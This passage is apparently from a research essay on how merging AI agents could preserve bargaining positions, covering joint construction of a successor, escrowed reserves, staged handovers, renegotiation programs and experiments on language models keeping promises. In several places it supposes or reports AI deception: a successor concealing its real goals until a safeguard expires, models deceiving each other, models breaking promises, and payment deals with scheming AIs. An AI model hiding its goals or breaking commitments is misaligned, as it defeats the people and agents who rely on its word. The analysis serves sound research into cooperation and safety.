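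If the outsider can see that an offer is stingy, the outsider and the player both gain by changing the contract so that the player accepts. The other side can foresee this, so the threat to reject a stingy offer is not credible. If the outsider can't see the offer, it may refuse to lower the fee because the offer might have been generous. The threat is then credible. This doesn't work in every game. Gerratana and Koçkesen give another game in which the contract has no effect, even though the outsider can see no more than in this one.

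C would be harder to bribe if it cared about A's goals, but B might then object to giving C so much power. A machine with no interests of its own couldn't accept a bribe, and Baliga and Sjöström allow the judge in their model to be a computer program, but the merged agent might tamper with such a program.

Baliga and Sjöström also describe earlier work in which colluders could make any side deal they liked, as if they had merged. They consider this too pessimistic, since a buyer and seller who could merge so easily wouldn't need a contract. But the assumption may be realistic for AI agents that can merge. C could join the merged agent in return for some weight in its utility function, leaving nobody outside to enforce the founding bargain.

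## Could merging agents keep an exit or a default to bargain from?

A and B lose their bargaining positions because they hand over everything and shut down. They might instead arrange the handover to preserve some of their old alternatives.

### Building the successor together

Tim Freeman proposed a merging procedure called secure joint construction. Two AIs agree on a program for the successor and build it together, each monitoring the work. They then transfer their resources to it and shut down. Dai, who developed the idea, wanted it to replace the courts that would otherwise enforce an agreement.

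A founder that transfers its resources first could lose everything if the other then keeps its own. Dai's solution makes the successor's behaviour depend on who has transferred. If B fails to transfer, the successor acts exactly as A would have, and if A fails to transfer, it acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the compromise only if both transfer.

The table applies this to the case where A could secure 36% of the resources alone and B could secure none. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

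| | B transfers | B holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A transfers | 0.873, 0.488 | 0.6, 0 |
| A holds back | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 |

Neither founder can lose by transferring, and each gains if the other also transfers. But the successor has to be able to tell whether a transfer is complete, since a founder could hide some of its resources.

The protection ends once both have transferred. From then on the successor carries out the compromise, and nothing that happens later will make it act as A would have. The founders could add a condition, such as acting for A alone if the weights ever change, but the successor would have to apply it to itself, and it probably would no longer want to once its weights had changed.

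### An archived copy with its own resources

To act exactly as A would have, the successor needs a working copy of A's decision procedure. The founders could archive a copy and have someone restore it if the merger went wrong. But a restored copy would have nothing to bargain with unless it had resources, so the founders would also have to set some aside for it.

If the founders lock away 36% of the resources for A's copy and the merged agent divides the rest 76/24, each founder's payoff falls by a fifth, because √0.64 = 0.8. A gets 0.698 instead of 0.873, and B gets 0.390 instead of 0.488. They could avoid this loss by letting the merged agent use the reserve until the copy claimed it, but the merged agent might then refuse to give it back.

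The reserve alone doesn't restore the old disagreement point. A originally got 76% because the other 64% would have gone to waste without a deal. The founders therefore have to specify what happens to that 64% if A's copy leaves.

| Use of the other 64% after A's copy leaves | Payoffs (A, B) | A's share if they bargain from there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: it goes to waste | 0.6, 0 | 76% |
| It all serves B's goals | 0.6, 0.8 | 36% |
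| The merged agent divides it 76/24 | 0.920, 0.390 | 85% |
| The merged agent applies its weights to the total, counting what A's copy took | 0.873, 0.488 | 76% |

In the last three rows, the payoffs already lie on the Pareto frontier, so nothing is left to bargain over. An ordinary merged agent would follow the last row. It would raise the share for A's goals from 36% back to 76%, so leaving would achieve nothing. If the 64% went to B, the exit would weaken A's bargaining position, because B would do better after A left than under the deal. Only the wasteful exit recreates the bargain that gave A 76%, but the merged agent would have every reason to cancel the waste when the time came.

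Someone also has to decide when to restore the copy. An outside custodian could do this, since an archived program can't act and a merged agent that prefers the present division won't restore it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying an AI that helps make future AIs safe, through a donation to a foundation that would further the AI's interests. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. A custodian for A's copy would have a harder job, because it would have to judge, and perhaps resist, an agent far stronger than itself.

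The reserve would also protect A less as the merged agent grew. With 1 unit of resources in total, leaving would be worthwhile for A's copy if A's share fell below 36%. If the total grew to 4 units and the reserve stayed at 0.36, a faulty merged agent could cut A's share to 9% before leaving became worthwhile. The merged agent would also control ten times as much as the copy. To keep the same protection, the reserve would have to grow to 1.44 units. Even then, the copy would lack everything the merged agent had learned since the merger.

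### Handing over in stages

Founders could instead transfer their resources in instalments, checking how the successor used each one. Either founder could refuse to send the next if it became suspicious.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies a similar protocol for promises to pay. In one example, two players each decide whether to join a project.

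| | Player 2 stays out | Player 2 joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 stays out | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 joins | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

If both join, they gain 7 in total, but player 2 loses 3. Player 1 can promise to pay player 2 if both join. If player 1 could settle this with a single promise, it would offer only about 1. Player 2 would then get about −2 by joining, which is no worse than staying out while player 1 joins, but less than the 0 it would get if both stayed out.

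Under Geffner and colleagues' protocol, each player can promise at most 1 per round, and another round happens only if both agree. Player 1 promises 1 in each of six rounds, after which joining is worth 4 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. If player 1 stops early, both stay out and get 0. The cap preserves this threat because no single promise is large enough to make a player join alone. Geffner and colleagues prove that small steps like these can achieve nearly any outcome that maximises the players' total payoff and leaves them all better off than an equilibrium of the original game. They compare the process to disarmament, in which countries give up weapons gradually so that none is suddenly defenceless.

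However, like permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the threat in this example wouldn't survive renegotiation. If player 1 stops after five promises, joining gives the players 5 and 2, while carrying out the threat gives both 0. Joining is also an equilibrium at that point, so if the players could talk, they would join anyway. If player 1 expects this, it will stop early.

A different difficulty arises near the end of a staged merger. *Gradualism and irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Each player cooperates more now because the other would otherwise stop raising its own level later. Cooperation therefore has to grow gradually, and if payoffs change smoothly, it never reaches the efficient level, however patient the players are. The shortfall does approach zero as they become very patient.

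Founders who relied only on the threat to withhold the next instalment would therefore have a reason to keep some resources back forever. Those resources would give them only a limited exit, and a successor that already held most of the resources might be able to take the rest. If the founders completed the transfer, they would lose even that exit.

### Exchanging hostages

Each side could also give the other a hostage, something valuable that it loses if it breaks the deal. A hostage makes cheating less attractive, compensates the victim and may signal that the giver intends to cooperate. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) contrasts such reciprocal acts, which protect a relationship, with credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Both kinds of act usually involve specialised investments that can't be undone.

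Suppose A lets B control the only factory that makes a component A needs for its goals. The factory is useless for B's goals, so B has little reason to seize it, but A would lose a lot if B shut it down. In return, B could let A control something that B needs and A has little use for. Exchanging hostages in this way would work while A and B were separate, but after a full merger neither agent would still exist to hold a hostage or fear losing one.

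If the merged agent had parts, each could keep control of something the other needed, such as a factory, as a hostage. This would give both parts some security but make production less efficient, because neither could reorganise the other's factory. Either part could also use its hostage to demand better terms, so what Williamson describes as a commitment could become a threat. The hostages would no longer protect either part once the merged agent could build replacement factories.

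### Programs that renegotiate

The founders could record a default without keeping any resources idle. They could write down their old disagreement payoffs, as in the founding point discussed earlier, or store programs that describe how each would have acted without a deal. Research on safe Pareto improvements shows what such programs could do.

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that none of them ends up worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea. For example, two parties that would otherwise go to war over land could agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the land as it would have had of winning the war. They need an estimate of those chances, but they don't have to agree on a fair division.

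*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies this to players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In its Scheduling Game, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time.

| | Player 2 picks slot 1 | Player 2 picks slot 2 | Player 2 picks slot 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
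| Player 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player expects the other to give way to a program that never compromises. Each then submits a program that always picks that player's favourite slot, so they don't meet and both get 0.

A renegotiation program contains a default program, such as "always pick slot 1", and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

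1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its own default against that program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both defaults played each other.
3. It applies both programs' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same result, it plays its part in that result. Otherwise it plays the default outcome.

If both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. But player 1's rule might replace it with slot 1 and player 2's with slot 2, and then the original problem returns.

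DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Player 1 can offer slot 1, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, together with every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either player. Player 2 can do the same with slot 2. Both sets then include slot 3, and no outcome in the overlap is better than slot 3 for either player.

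This outcome, (1, 1), is the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff it gets at any efficient outcome. Player 1 gets 1 if it concedes completely by accepting slot 2, and player 2 gets 1 if it accepts slot 1. Being willing to fall back on slot 3 therefore doesn't reward a player for holding out, since the player could get 1 by conceding.

Adding slot 3 to every offer could still hurt player 1, because the fixed rule might choose it when the players would otherwise have agreed on something player 1 preferred. To prevent this, each program reads the other's code and adds the fallback only where it would improve the result. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate up to the Pareto meet minimum, and that if all are willing, each gets at least its payoff there.

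The proof assumes that the players know all the payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly and submit their programs independently. They must also believe that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A player that expects to do equally well with two programs must choose the one that accepts more outcomes. Even under these assumptions, the players may have no reason to aim for anything better than the Pareto meet minimum.

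### What the guarantee would do for A and B

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains the same result in plain language and describes it as a way to replace the disagreement point. In its example, two nations can divide territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each 50. Each nation's worst efficient outcome is to give up all the territory and get 0. The nations can therefore agree that if talks fail, they will accept an outcome worth 0 to each instead of fighting. Neither should expect this to weaken its position as long as both make the same demands as before.

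For A and B, the efficient outcomes run from A getting everything to B getting everything. Each agent's worst efficient payoff is 0, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). A deadlock that leaves all the resources idle already gives them that. The guarantee could stop the parts of a merged agent from fighting in ways that leave both below 0, but it wouldn't end a deadlock or protect A's 76%.

The method also depends on default programs that someone can still run. Every attempt to renegotiate starts by working out what the defaults would do against each other. A's default might be to take 36% of the resources and leave. The merged agent could store that program, but running it after the merger wouldn't produce the same result, because A no longer has anything to take.

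The merged agent could instead run the defaults in a simulation of the world as it was before the merger. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a related idea in its 2026 agenda, in which agents bargain as they otherwise would but, if they fail to agree, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. For A and B, an accurate simulation could also estimate how A would have fared if the total had grown to 4 units, which a recorded payoff can't do. But the result would depend on who ran the simulation and on its assumptions, and a part of the merged agent that expected a bad result might refuse to honour it.

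### How early commitments can close off the option

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda is mainly about how AI systems or their developers could lose the chance to use safe Pareto improvements. In one of its examples, two agents bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Renegotiation programs could leave both demands unchanged but replace the device with a less destructive struggle for control. The agents lose this option if the second agent irrevocably commits to using the device before anyone considers renegotiation.

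The agenda separates two ways of losing the option:

- *Incentive lock-out.* The agents could still use an improvement but no longer want to. One might fear that the other will demand more because failure has become less costly, so it will take part only if its participation doesn't raise the other's demands.
- *Implementation lock-out.* An early decision makes an improvement impossible to carry out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI from ever changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, which is a harmless extra goal that gives others something to threaten in place of what the AI really cares about.

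A merger could cause the second problem. Founders who want their bargain to last have good reason to build a successor that never changes its utility function, but such a successor might be unable to adopt a surrogate goal when a third AI threatened it. The founders could write an exception for surrogate goals into their bargain, but a faulty successor might use that exception to change its weights.

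The agenda also identifies a flaw in DiGiovanni and colleagues' second algorithm, which uses sets of outcomes. The algorithm offers the fallback to anyone who uses the same type of program, however aggressively they bargain, so a player has little to lose by demanding more. The likely solution is to withdraw the offer from players who bargain aggressively, but the Center on Long-Term Risk still has to confirm formally that this works. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument doesn't require players to commit simultaneously, but this result also needs more checking.

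More recently, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid having to predict the default. Their players announce moves in a "token game" and commit in advance to what each combination of moves will lead to. In one example, a version of chicken, player 2 can also concede. Player 2 would normally never concede, because swerving is always better for player 2. But if player 2 does concede, player 1 gets 8 and can share some of it.

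| Announced moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs | How the players produce the new payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They hold a lottery between both daring and both swerving |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

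Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choices and should make the same moves as before, but no outcome is worse for either of them. They don't have to agree on who would have won the original game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made such improvements much more common and larger. They also show that if players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the announced moves, improvements exist in almost every game where the total payoff can vary. Their earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), relies on commitments that the players can verify afterwards.

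Two founders who disagreed about what would happen without a merger could use a token game before merging. After merging, they could use one only if the merged agent still had parts that could choose moves, make payments and check that the others had kept their promises.

### How learning agents handle commitments

Experiments with current agents test simpler promises than a merger would require. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models crossed a board of coloured squares, spending a chip of the matching colour on each move. The two models started with different colours, so they often needed each other's chips. Each could promise to spend its own chips on some of the other's later moves, but nothing forced it to keep the promise.

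Without contracts, the players failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts before the game. Some contracts became code that transferred the chips automatically. Others stayed in ordinary language, and another model decided whether the contract covered each move.

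| Contract | Games in which both players reached the goal when each needed the other |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61% |
| Ordinary language | 46% |
| Code | 79% |

The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones. But players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer additional trades, often saying the contract was enough when it wasn't.

On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone, which gave it a strong outside option. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger player's. Contracts that divided points instead of squares were often very unequal, and the stronger player did well with take-it-or-leave-it offers. So the effect of an outside option depended on what the players negotiated over. All six models were older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, and each played only against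 itself. Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation for future work.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents with a default that stays available throughout. At every step, each agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The agents carry out the plan if all of them commit; otherwise, they all act independently. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and their agents earned more than agents trained with several other methods. An agent that has merged can no longer decline in this way.

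Reading another agent's code doesn't remove the need for trust. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found both cooperation and deception among language models that could inspect each other's programs. Inspection is also less useful if an agent can change its code afterwards, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes. Secure joint construction deals with this by having both founders watch the successor being built, but that doesn't show them how the successor will later change itself.

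### Is a live exit worth its cost?

The main objection to keeping an exit is that it gives the parts a reason to keep fighting over bargaining power. Suppose the parts bargain afresh from their current exits, and A's part can spend 5% of all resources to raise what it could secure alone from 36% to 64%. Under the Nash solution, A's share then rises from 76% to 84% of the original total, while B's falls from 24% to 11%. A's part would make this investment even though it benefits nobody else, and B's part would have similar reason to invest in its own exit.

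An irreversible merger ends the contest, though it doesn't prevent such spending beforehand. Founders can also limit the problem by letting a part leave without letting it reopen the terms, as under limited commitment. A's part would then gain nothing by raising its exit to 64%.

The case for an exit is that an irreversible merger requires much more trust at the start. Suppose the successor might be defective and serve neither founder. Without an exit, A gets 0.873 if the successor works and 0 if it doesn't, compared with a certain 0.6 if it refuses to merge. A will therefore merge only if the chance of a defect is below about 31%. A founder with a better alternative needs more assurance because it has more to lose. If A could secure 64% alone, the Nash solution would give it 0.935, and it would merge only if the chance of a defect were below about 14%.

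With a locked reserve of 36% that a custodian would reliably release to A's copy, A gets 0.698 if the successor works and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it is willing to merge however likely a defect is. A prefers this to merging without a reserve if the chance of a defect is above about 23%. Between 23% and 31%, B has reason to refuse the reserve, since A would merge without it. Above 31%, B should accept the reserve, because A would not merge without it.

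A temporary reserve would reduce the founders' losses. If they locked up the 36% for only the first tenth of the merged agent's useful life, each would lose about 2% of its payoff instead of 20%. If any defect appeared immediately, A would want this protection whenever the chance of a defect was above about 3%. The contest over exits would also end when the reserve expired. But a trial period can't reveal every defect, and a successor concealing its real goals could wait to act on them until the reserve was gone.
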